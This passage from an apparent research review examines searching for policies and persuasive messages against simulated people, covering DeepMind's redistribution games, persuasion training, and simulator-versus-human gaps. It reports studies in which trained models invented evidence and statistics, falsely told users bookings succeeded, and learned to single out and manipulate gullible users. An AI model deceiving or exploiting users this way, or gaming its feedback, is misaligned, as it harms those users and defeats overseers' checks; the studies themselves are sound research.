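A last experiment tested whether the benefit would fade with experience. Groups played three games in a row, each about 27 rounds long. From the first game to the third, the amount kept rose under the second planner and fell under the proportional rule, so players did not learn to defeat the planner, at least over three games. Simulations predicted that the first planner could sustain the pool for an average of 271 rounds, but no human game lasted nearly that long.

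### Alternating between people and search

In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) collected new human data regularly during the search. They used the investment game again and started with a random redistribution rule. In each of seven cycles, between 42 and 101 new groups played under the latest rule. The researchers retrained the virtual players on all the data so far, then improved the rule by having it compete against a copy of itself for the virtual players' votes. They never trained it against the liberal egalitarian rule it would later be tested against.

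The final rule used about a quarter as many human games as the Democratic AI rule and won almost the same share of real votes against that rival, 54.3%. The evidence that it truly beat the liberal egalitarian rule is weaker, because the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The simulation went out of date within a few cycles. On data from the fourth cycle, prediction error was 23.3% higher for the second cycle's virtual players than for the fourth cycle's, and 13.8% higher for the third cycle's. Balaguer and colleagues attribute this to people changing their behaviour as the rule changed. The figures probably exaggerate that change, because later virtual players had also learned from more games, and the fourth cycle's virtual players had trained on the data used in the comparison.

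Balaguer and colleagues allowed only 2,000 planner updates in each of the first six cycles and 10,000 in the last. They say that searching longer between visits to real players saves money but relies on the virtual players to predict behaviour under less familiar rules.

In simulation, each cycle's rule won more votes than its predecessors. Real players' votes during training couldn't confirm this improvement, because both games they compared used the same rule. None of the DeepMind studies had people vote on rules from successive stages of one search, so the studies don't show whether the rules' true value peaked before the search ended.

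### Why the rules worked with people

Fitting the simulation to human play helped the resulting rule win votes. A further Democratic AI experiment trained a second planner on virtual players that adjusted their contributions to maximize their own return instead of imitating people. These players still voted by the formula derived from human votes, so the experiment mainly tests how much realistic contributions matter. Among 184 groups of real players, 57.2% of votes went to the rule trained on imitated players. The other rule paid the poorer majority so generously that rich players soon stopped contributing, which hurt everyone. When all players started with equal coins, however, the two rules did about equally well.

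Human data may matter less when a planner is not trained to win votes. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner trained only on self-interested learning agents to maximize the group's total return. When people played, it still produced higher total returns than several standard rules. Because this goal did not depend on votes, training did not reward the planner for favouring the poorer majority at the rich player's expense. The human test covered only one level of inequality, and the researchers discarded 39% of responses because players had dropped out.

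The planners were not built from a language model, but no experiment tested whether this helped. They started with no knowledge of people, so they could not bring along misconceptions from web text. But everything they learned about people came from the virtual players, so they would have shared any consistent mistake in the simulation, as would an adviser fine-tuned on simulated scores. The human voters provided the independent check. It probably mattered more that the virtual players learned from people's decisions in the same game, not from text about how people behave. Researchers could separate the two effects by having a language model propose rules for the same virtual players, then putting those rules to a human vote.

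A small policy space may also have protected the search. The Democratic AI planner could neither create nor destroy money, had no memory of earlier rounds and had to treat players with the same coins and contributions alike. These limits leave little room for the equivalent of a legal loophole. The pool study did give its planner a memory, and a version without one did slightly worse with people. The rule with a single adjustable exponent did about as well as the first planner. Giving the planner more freedom therefore did no visible harm, but even the largest of these policy spaces is tiny compared with the range of possible housing policies.

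In both Democratic AI and the pool study, some of the training games were played under earlier versions of the planner. The effect of this fresh human data is harder to isolate, because none of the studies compared its final rule with one trained on the same number of human games but without any from earlier planners. The success of the simple pool rule shows that virtual players can sometimes predict reactions to a rule they have no data on. But that rule only blends equal and proportional sharing, and the training data contained many games under such blends.

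The second pool planner doesn't settle the matter either. When the researchers retrained, they enlarged the virtual players' memory from 64 units to 512 and doubled the planner's, according to the study's preprint, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues' *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024). They never compared the first and second planners in the same human experiment. The first tied with the simple rule in a test with 40 groups per rule, and the second beat it in a test with 80. The larger sample alone might explain why only the second test found a difference.

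All these results come from short games with a few numerical choices, in which researchers could record the behaviour they needed to simulate. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, a review that covers this work, caution that results from such simulations are valid only to the extent that the model is plausible and fits the data reliably. Games of this kind take under half an hour, and HCMD-zero's data cost about $40,000. A city would need much longer to keep its model's fit up to date. If tenants have to live with a voucher for three years before the city knows what they think of it, seven cycles would take 21 years. Balaguer and colleagues also say their method is suitable only where it is safe to try unfinished policies on people, which limits its use for something as important as housing.

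## Messages trained to win over simulated customers and voters

The virtual players in DeepMind's games had learned from thousands of recorded human decisions. A company testing a sales pitch, or a party testing a campaign message, can get a simulated audience much more cheaply by asking a language model to play the readers. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025, revised 2026), El and Zou trained models to win over such an audience. Real people compared sales pitches from only one trained model with those from its untrained version, and they too preferred the trained model's. But training usually also increased unsupported claims and other harmful content.

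### Learning from an audience's choices

Two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product listings, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played twenty personas, each with a short biography. One published example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The personas compared two versions of a text and chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like.

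El and Zou tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing version and trains the writer to imitate the winner. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the writer to predict the personas' comments on both versions.

This search was weak compared with the 10 million simulated games used to develop DeepMind's redistribution rule. The simulated audience compared only two versions at a time, and each training run took an hour or two on a single chip.

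### Gains beside harms

El and Zou then had each trained model compete with its untrained version before the simulated audience. The gain is the trained model's share of choices minus 50%, in percentage points. They used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check the texts for harmful content. Each pair of figures below lists rejection fine-tuning first and text feedback second.

| Task and harm | Writer | Gain in points | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
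|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |

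Harm increased most clearly in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled under text feedback. But Llama's posts became more popular with the audience while disinformation fell by 15% or 29%, depending on the method. Llama had started with far more disinformation than Qwen, and after text feedback the two models' rates were similar.

The detector also checked for two other harms. Populist language, such as one candidate's promise to stand against the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", rose by between 6% and 13%. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts rose by between 6% and 40%, though it never appeared in more than 2% of posts. Across the ten combinations of writer and harm, only disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell.

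The study's abstract pairs a 4.9-point gain in elections with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but these figures come from different runs. The run with 22.3% more disinformation gained only 2.4 points, and Llama's 4.9-point gain came with a 26% increase. The rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches could easily be chance, because the untrained model's rate varied between 1.8% and 2.5% across three runs.

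"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. The detector checked whether a text contained any number or statistic that was missing from the source. One trained model's post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, where the article had reported at least 78. The detector would also flag a correct figure taken from elsewhere and miss a false claim that contained no numbers.

The flagged content can explain only a small part of most gains. Even if every additional flagged text turned an even contest into a certain win, these texts would account for less than 0.2 of the 5.9 points gained by Llama's sales pitches under text feedback, and about 1.6 of the 7.5 gained by Qwen's posts. The rest came from changes that the detector didn't count as disinformation or misrepresentation. Some of these changes were presumably just better writing, in which case a company could remove the flagged texts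 and keep most of the benefit.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by a random age, sex, education, income and type of area. On average, the gains were at least as large as before. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by an average of 18% and 19%, but disinformation in elections did not change overall. In one run, Qwen gained 4 points while its disinformation fell by 12%. GPT-4o mini played both the original and the new personas, so the way a developer describes the simulated people can affect which harmful behaviors training rewards.

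### What real shoppers preferred

El and Zou tested whether the gains would carry over to people by showing two groups of 20 online participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products. In each pair, one pitch came from the trained model and the other from its untrained version. Participants chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. El and Zou excluded two people who failed attention checks. Of the remaining 925 answers, 520 (56.2%) favoured the trained model.

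The gain with people was therefore 6.2 points, compared with 5.9 in simulation. This is good evidence that simulated approval can transfer to real people, and the search didn't visibly inflate the simulated gain. The close match is partly luck, though. Even if all 925 answers were independent, the real gain could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 points, and the range is wider in practice because only 38 people gave the answers.

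Both audiences also had to choose one of two pitches, which hides a common fault of simulated customers, that they are too willing to buy. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites research in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real non-buyers. A simulator could overstate demand for a product and still predict correctly which pitch people prefer.

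A pitch may also fail to increase sales even if people say it would make them more likely to buy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on people's attitudes and its effects on their behaviour, such as signing petitions.

El and Zou tested only one trained model on people, on one task, and in that case the measured harm had barely changed. They did not test campaign statements or social media posts on people. The experiment therefore doesn't show real people preferring a trained model whose harmful content had clearly increased. Real voters might notice an invented statistic, or know enough about a candidate to doubt it. El and Zou acknowledge that people's outside knowledge could lead them to penalise fabrications, which would weaken the incentive to make things up.

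The closest evidence on elections from real people comes from conversations with AI rather than campaign statements. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically lowered factual accuracy.

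### An audience and a harm detector from one developer

The models that wrote the messages came from Alibaba and Meta, while the simulated audience (GPT-4o mini) and the harm detector (GPT-4o) both came from OpenAI, which could hide some of the harm. If both OpenAI models overlook a certain kind of exaggeration, the audience would reward it, training would make it more common, and the detector would not count it. The detector might also be lenient towards models that had learned from GPT-4o mini's comments, since AI judges tend to favour models trained on text from a related model.

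El and Zou checked the detector by hand on 100 texts, 20 for each type of harm in each task, and it agreed with the human labels on 88. It did worst on unsafe encouragement, missing 4 of 10 harmful posts. The human labels are valuable because they come from outside OpenAI's models, and they suggest that most of the harm the detector reported was real. The disinformation test also depends relatively little on tastes the models share, because anyone can check whether a number appears in the source.

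But the sample is too small to rule out a shared blind spot. If people read ten randomly chosen unflagged sales pitches and found nothing wrong, up to about a quarter of the unflagged pitches could still be misleading. The detector flagged at most 2.6% of pitches in the main experiment, so it could have missed many more misleading pitches than it caught.

El and Zou also tried GPT-4o mini as the writer, so the same model wrote the messages and played the audience. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. After rejection fine-tuning, the model gained 8.1 points in sales, more than Llama's 6.3, but only 1.7 on social media, less than either Qwen or Llama. Using the same model in both roles therefore didn't consistently make the audience easier to win over. El and Zou report only the gains for this pairing, so it is unclear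 whether the detector would have missed more harm in text from a model more closely related to it.

### When the audience can't check the evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) applied stronger optimization in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using Qwen models for every role. Their data came from criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had three messages to persuade a juror, using only a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror and reported a probability of guilt after each message. They trained the prosecutor with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for raising that probability.

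When a sceptical juror started at 10%, the untrained prosecutors raised the probability by 37 or 49 points, depending on model size. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one trial, held no later than 1913, the prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub.

A real juror would probably have laughed at the video, but the simulated juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The experiment therefore shows more about the effects of training with a credulous audience than about what persuades people. Wei and colleagues did not test a human audience. They found a similar trade-off between persuasion and honesty when a DeepSeek model played the juror, but the only change was which company had developed the juror's model.

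The same Qwen model played both the juror and the auditor. It caught the inventions as the auditor, when it could see the list of evidence that it didn't have as the juror. A checker with the same lineage as the audience can therefore be useful if it has information the audience lacks and a different question to answer. In the city's case, an adviser with access to the housing department's records could catch a false promise in a draft that simulated residents had rated highly, even if the same model played the adviser and the residents.

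Computer science students agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on 30 transcripts. This supports the auditor's reliability, although the students saw its verdicts before giving their own. None of the transcripts came from the prosecutors trained on persuasion alone, where invention was most common.

As training progressed, the prosecutors became worse at spotting falsehoods, accepting more of the same fabricated claims as true. Wei and colleagues then trained them to recognise fabrications. The prosecutors learned to do this almost perfectly but still used about as many prohibited tactics as before. An adviser's ability to spot a false claim is therefore weak evidence that its own drafts are honest.

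Subtracting points for each prohibited tactic worked better. It cut the number of these tactics by a little over half, but the prosecutors' persuasive effect grew by only about a quarter. Coercive language fell more than false or distorted claims did. The same auditor supplied the penalties and measured the improvement, so the prosecutors could in principle have learned to use prohibited tactics that it missed. The students' review included transcripts from prosecutors trained with the penalty, which makes this less likely. Training the prosecutors on honest examples written by GPT-5.4 mini before applying the penalty gave the best results.

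### Manipulation aimed at a few users

An average score can hide who is being harmed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. Llama-3-8B was the main model they trained, and it also played the users in most settings. After each round of conversations, they used the top-rated sixteenth as examples to follow and the bottom-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid.

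In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a table or a flight, but the booking system always returned an error they couldn't see. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described problems such as addiction or anger, and "gameable" users gave the chatbot high ratings when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from notes on their character, and it gave the others sensible advice. It told an independent-minded restaurant owner to look for the causes of his rage, but when the notes described the same man as easily influenced, it told him to shout at his staff and family more often.

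The chatbot could learn which users to exploit without being told that they were gullible. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so sooner than when the notes described their gullibility.

Ordinary checks can easily miss an adviser that misleads only a few people. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. In a simulated city of 5,000 residents, 2% is 100 people. If an adviser sent every resident a personal letter about the voucher and misled only those 100, a random sample of 50 letters would include no misleading ones about 36% of the time.

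Williams and colleagues used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings and backfired in others. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter and the chatbot came from different developers, so using a model of different lineage was not enough to catch the subtler tactic.

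The researchers had instructed the gameable users to behave as they did, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice. It shows only that a chatbot can learn through training to find such people if they exist. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, citing the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to such a chatbot.

### Mispredicted approval and misplaced approval

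A simulated score can be wrong about a policy or message for two different reasons. If s and q are again the simulated score and the true value, and p is the approval that real people would give, then

s − q = (s − p) + (p − q)

The first difference is mispredicted approval, where the simulator is wrong about what people will like. The second is misplaced approval, where people like something that is worse than they think, or at least worse by the standard the user cares about.

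The city's voucher had a simulated score of 66, but its true value, the average rating tenants would give it after three years, was 58. Suppose real tenants would rate it 62 on first reading the draft. Then 4 points of the 8-point error are mispredicted approval, because the simulation overestimated the tenants' first rating. The other 4 are misplaced approval, because the tenants themselves expect too much of the voucher. Surveying tenants before the launch would remove only the first 4 points.

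El and Zou found little of the first kind of error in their test with shoppers. The test can't measure the second kind, because people choosing between two pitches don't know whether the watch case is really silicone, as one trained model claimed in a product description. The lying booking assistant is a clearer example. A simulator may accurately predict that a customer will be delighted to hear that a table is confirmed, even though the customer has no table.

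Making the simulated population more realistic reduces mispredicted approval but can make misplaced approval worse. Some of the messages found by searching against a poor simulator exploit quirks that real people don't share. If the simulator is perfect, every message that works on it will also work on real people, including messages that mislead them.

An adviser and a simulator from different developers can also share misplaced approval, because both can learn it from people's ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, fine-tuned Llama on the preferences of real people and had 530 of them return to compare the resulting models. The participants preferred the fine-tuned models, which had also become more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects, which they did not measure. If developers train both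 an adviser and a simulator on ratings like these, the adviser may learn to flatter simulated residents who have learned to approve of flattery.

A second survey would not expose this error, because its respondents would probably be misled in the same way as those in the first. The two-anchor method from the city's example needs anchors whose errors are unrelated, so it also fails if both anchors measure approval. At least one has to measure something else, such as how many buyers return the product after a sales pitch, or how many claims in a campaign statement match the record.

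Whether a message counts as an error also depends on whose goals are used to judge it. For a campaign that cares only about winning votes, an invented statistic that works on real voters is not an error. The voters, who have to live with the result, would judge it differently. An adviser that serves the campaign faithfully has no reason to warn it about such a message unless someone has made honesty part of the goal.

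## Simulated people compared with real ones

Real shoppers preferred the trained model's sales pitches by about as much as El and Zou's simulated audience did. In other comparisons, simulated people have matched real ones less closely. In a search for the best policy, the direction of a simulator's errors matters at least as much as their size.

### Customers who make the job easy

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Each person or model played a customer, such as someone who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and dealt with the same AI agent. The table shows some of the differences, with the simulator named in brackets where a figure is for a single model.

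| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |
| Identifying details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Short turns | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns that switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

Real customers often began with a vague request for help, while simulated ones tended to give a name, an email address and an order number right away. When something went wrong, real customers were more likely to accuse the agent, while simulated ones were more likely to suggest another way forward. Tests with the easiest simulated customers missed about two in five of the failures that the agent had with real people.

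Simulated users also rated the agent more favorably overall. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, which is 55% of the scale's range, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. But it rated task completion 0.15 points lower than people did.

A search would tend to select services that suit simulated customers. If simulated tenants hand over every document at the first request, a voucher scheme that demands six documents will score almost as well as one that demands two.

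Better models and better instructions don't reliably fix this. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not consistently closer to people. When the researchers rewrote one model's instructions to correct the faults they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks. The agent did worse with four models that other developers had built to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, probably because those models followed the task instructions poorly.

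The people in the experiment were also playing a role, with no flight or refund of their own at stake. Real customers could be more impatient than the participants, which would widen the gap, or they could be more careful.

Simulated opinion surveys err differently. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report from September, found that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same report, adds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

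### Two vaccination trials

A city choosing between policies needs to know how much difference each one would make. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested whether simulated people can predict this. They simulated two field experiments that had tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana, where official records showed who got vaccinated. They used GPT-4o as released, and four open-weight models both as released and after further training. The training data came from related trials and surveys, from a pilot sample of a fifth of the trial, or from both. They compared the predictions with results from the 60% of the trial they had held back.

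Training on the pilot made the simulated populations look realistic. More than 80% of the vaccination rates they produced were within sampling error of the real ones. But the simulated treatment effects also came from the pilot, including its chance errors. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among people held out of the training data. The pilot had shown a rise of only 1.6 points, and the models predicted 1.6 to 2.8.

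In Ghana, the pilot had only ten or eleven villages per treatment, and by chance it made the larger cash payment look harmful. The models mostly learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates, and this was of little use in other villages. Village names explained 96% to 99% of the variation in the models' predictions.

A forecast that no treatment would have any effect did about as well as the pilot-trained models. In Sweden, its typical error was 2.3 points, compared with 2.3 to 3.0 for the models. In Ghana, it was 10.2 points, compared with 6.1 to 13.3. The estimates from real people were so noisy that errors of this size don't prove the models wrong, but there is no evidence here that the models had learned the effects.

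Batistoni and colleagues did not use the models to choose a treatment, but their figures for Sweden show what would have happened if they had. The trial had five treatments, so picking the one with the highest predicted effect is a best-of-five search. The table gives the average results for each group of models, in percentage points.

| Extra training data | Predicted effect of the model's first choice | Real effect of that choice |
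|---|---|---|
| None (5 models) | 24.8 | 0.5 |
| Related trials and surveys (4 models) | 19.4 | 2.5 |
| Pilot (4 models) | 2.4 | −1.0 |
| Related trials and surveys, then pilot (4 models) | 2.3 | 4.7 |

The best choice was the payment, at 4.7, and a random choice would have averaged 0.8. None of the five released models ranked the payment first. The models overstated the effect by an average of 7.5 points across all the treatments, but by 24 points for their own first choices. Choosing from only five options therefore tripled the error.

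Three of the four models trained on the pilot alone ranked the treatment without reminders first, although it had the worst result in the trial. All four models trained on both sources ranked the payment first, but it also ranked first in the pilot's estimates, which used no language model. This is a small test, and the payment was the only Swedish treatment with an effect distinguishable from zero in the trial, so the ranking of the other four may be due to chance.

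In three of the four models trained only on related trials and surveys, the wording of the treatment explained 61% to 72% of the variation in predictions, compared with 0.2% of the variation in what people actually did. A search could exploit this weakness, because an adviser that kept rewording a draft would change its simulated score a lot but people's actual behavior hardly at all.

### When the policy changes the person

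Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, describe user drift, an error in simulated comparisons of two treatments. It occurs when the treatment changes who the simulated person is. In their example, a language model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general ones. To make the conversation coherent, the model may play a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second. If the second man reports more satisfaction, it may be because the second coach is better or because that man is easier to please.

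This can't happen in a randomized trial, because the participants have their histories before they meet a coach. A language model learned from text in which different kinds of people encounter different things, so it fills in the missing details of a person partly from the treatment. For a persona with stated traits L, the average simulated response to treatment a is

sum over types of person X of [average response of X to a] · P(X | a, L)

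In a randomized trial, the last term would be P(X | L), which is the same for every treatment.

To see how drift could mislead the city, suppose that past voters would rate either of two voucher drafts at 80 and non-voters would rate either at 50. The first draft uses the language of tenants' campaigns, and 70% of the residents who read it turn out to be past voters. The second uses official language, and only 40% of its readers are past voters. The drafts then score 71 and 62, although nobody prefers the first. Matching the census on age, income and household doesn't prevent this, because the prompt doesn't specify voting history. A search over hundreds of drafts would favour whatever wording produces the residents who give the highest ratings.

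To test for drift, researchers ask simulated people about something the treatment can't change, which statisticians call a negative control. Lin and colleagues compare the answers under different treatments using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each answer occurs. In the city's example, the shares of past voters and non-voters each differ by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. Without drift, the distance would be close to zero, though small samples produce some difference by chance.

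Lin and colleagues ran one experiment in which simulated survey respondents read a leading statement before a political question, and two in which they discussed a book or a film with an AI agent that praised or criticized it. The negative controls, questions whose answers the treatment should not change, included race, citizenship, party and political ideology. The answers shifted with the treatment across several families of models. Race and citizenship are the most convincing controls, since a real person might report a slightly different ideology after reading a leading statement. In the film experiment, the answers of the two smallest and oldest models shifted very little, perhaps because these models infer less from context, so better models may not solve the problem.

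The proposed remedy is to ask the simulated people for more details about themselves, pick one answer at random from both treatments, and write it into the persona for both. Adding general traits such as region, income and education at first increased drift in several models, while adding answers to questions closely related to the topic usually reduced it. The measured treatment effects also changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted them. In the conversations, however, one model barely improved. A low distance can also mean that the chosen controls are unrelated to the trait that is drifting.

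### Picking the winning headline

Headline tests come closer to a policy search, because an editor wants the best of several options and clicks later show which it was. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of randomized headline tests between 2013 and 2015. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* uses 2,892 pairs of headlines from these tests whose click rates clearly differed. When asked which headline it would click, a small Qwen model with 8 billion parameters chose the more popular one 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. When asked which headline had got more clicks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time. After training on clicks from earlier tests, the Qwen model reached 86.5%.

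The untrained small model tended to rank headlines with a question mark above their rivals, although those headlines lost more often. If an adviser wrote 200 headlines and kept the one the model ranked highest, it would probably be a question. Opus's predictions were in the right direction but showed less than half of the real effect. Training on clicks corrected the error, though such training doesn't help equally everywhere. For news articles, a prompted model did about as well as a click-trained one when both were given the reader's history, and models given only the text were barely better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

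Giving the simulated readers identities can make selection worse. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten demographic personas with a generic reader on 188 Upworthy tests that had a clear winner, using thirty scores per headline for each method. "Captured lift" is 0 if the method picks the worst headline and 1 if it picks the best.

| Model | Method | Picked the winner | Captured lift |
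|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Ten personas | 39.1% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Generic reader | 54.8% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | Ten personas | 42.0% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generic reader | 61.7% | 0.65 |

Even the best method here fell short of the best headline by 35% of the gap between the worst and best headlines, and the panels fell short by more than half of that gap. Maiorano did not isolate why personas did worse, and the panel did better in a less controlled comparison on Reddit posts. A city therefore shouldn't assume that simulating 5,000 detailed residents will lead to a better choice than asking the same model one plain question.

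### Keeping the best five messages or the best twenty-five

An organisation often keeps several messages instead of one. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of selection with 124 messages meant to help people stop smoking. A group of 301 young smokers had already rated ten messages each on five-point scales. Language models then simulated each smoker, using a personal profile and seven of that person's ratings, and predicted the other three. Han and colleagues selected the K messages with the highest predicted ratings, for K from 5 to 25. They compared the human ratings of these messages with those of a random selection and of the K messages that people had rated highest.

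The models' choices consistently beat random selection. They fell short of the best possible choice by less than half a point, and the shortfall shrank as K grew.

Part of that shrinkage is arithmetic, since a selection of all 124 messages can't fall short. The table gives an example in which message quality is normally distributed and the predictions correlate with it at 0.6. The figures are standard deviations above the average message.

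| Messages kept (K) | Best possible choice | Model's choice | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions are equally accurate in every row and always capture 60% of the possible gain. The shortfall is largest when K is 1, which is the case for a city that can adopt only one housing policy. Han and colleagues' smallest selection was five.

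Their result may still be better than it looks. Each message had only about 24 ratings, so the highest human scores were partly due to chance, which the comparison counts as quality. If individual ratings vary by about one point, the top five messages would appear about 0.4 points better than average even if all 124 were equally good. Much of the shortfall of under half a point could therefore be noise in the human ratings.

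This is evidence that language models can help narrow down a list, though the conditions were favourable. The models knew how each smoker had rated similar messages. Researchers had written all the messages before any model scored them, so none had been through a search that could exploit the models' mistakes. The smokers also rated only how helpful the messages seemed, and nobody measured whether they smoked less.

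### Training an assistant on simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger search and then tested the result on people. They used reinforcement learning to train a small AI assistant in conversations with simulated users, while other language models scored the conversations. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and the other was the same model after training on real people's messages to chatbots.

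In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained on role-played users won 50.6% of comparisons with its untrained version. This shows no detectable gain or harm, even though its scores had risen in training. The assistant trained on the human-based simulator won 58.1%.

The assistant, both simulators and one of the two models that scored the conversations came from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model family was therefore the same in the failure and the success, and the difference came from the human data. DeepMind's games support this, since their virtual players had also learned from recorded human behaviour.

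On a benchmark scored by AI judges, the assistant trained on the human-based simulator beat its untrained version 68.4% of the time, ten percentage points more than in the test with people. The two tests used different tasks, so the AI judges may not be the only cause of the gap. Suh and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare more simulators. Role-played users became more useful when conversations began with real people's opening messages and when the instructions described behaviour such as impatience, but they never matched the human-based simulator. Enlarging the human-based simulator brought a clear gain, but using a larger model to role-play the users did not.

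Suh and colleagues also ran a form of the transfer test that the tax studies lacked, pairing each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. Assistants trained on role-played users did much worse with the human-based simulator, while the assistant trained on the human-based simulator also did well with role-played users. The transfer test thus revealed the same problem as the human study, at much lower cost. It worked because one of the simulators contained evidence about real people, and switching between two role-playing models might have revealed nothing.

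### Why average accuracy does not certify the winner

Accuracy on past policies is weak evidence of accuracy on the policy a search picks, as Bastani and colleagues' treatment example showed. In the Swedish vaccination trial, the released models' measured overstatement for their first choices was more than three times their average overstatement across all treatments. A city that saw only the average would have had no sign of the larger error.

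Choosing correctly between pairs doesn't guarantee picking the best of several options either. The click-trained model that chose correctly in 86.5% of headline pairs picked the best headline in only 46.1% of full tests, which had about four headlines each. The headlines in those pairs clearly differed in performance, while a full test can include near-ties, so many of the misses were probably headlines almost as good as the best. But a search produces many near-ties, and errors determine which of those options wins.

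A simulated population can also match past data on the wrong quantity. Batistoni and colleagues trained simulated populations on pilot data, and these reproduced vaccination rates well but did not reliably predict what would change those rates. The team concludes that researchers should validate synthetic participants on the effect they are meant to forecast, and compare their predictions with forecasts that use no model.

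Surveying real tenants about the winning draft can take much less work than validating the simulator. In the city's example, the best of 100 drafts scored 85 but was worth 68. If tenants' ratings have a standard deviation of 25, a fresh survey of about 17 tenants would detect that 17-point gap four times out of five. Showing that the draft is worse than the existing scheme, which is worth 70, would take about 2,450 people in each of two groups. A small survey can expose a badly inflated score, but it can't settle a close decision, nor would it show whether tenants' approval was misplaced.

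Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for AI agents. Developers would compare many agents in simulation, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents' ranking stayed the same. They accept that agreement among several simulators makes a result less likely to depend on one model, but they don't consider it a substitute for testing with people.

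### The dispute over preconditions

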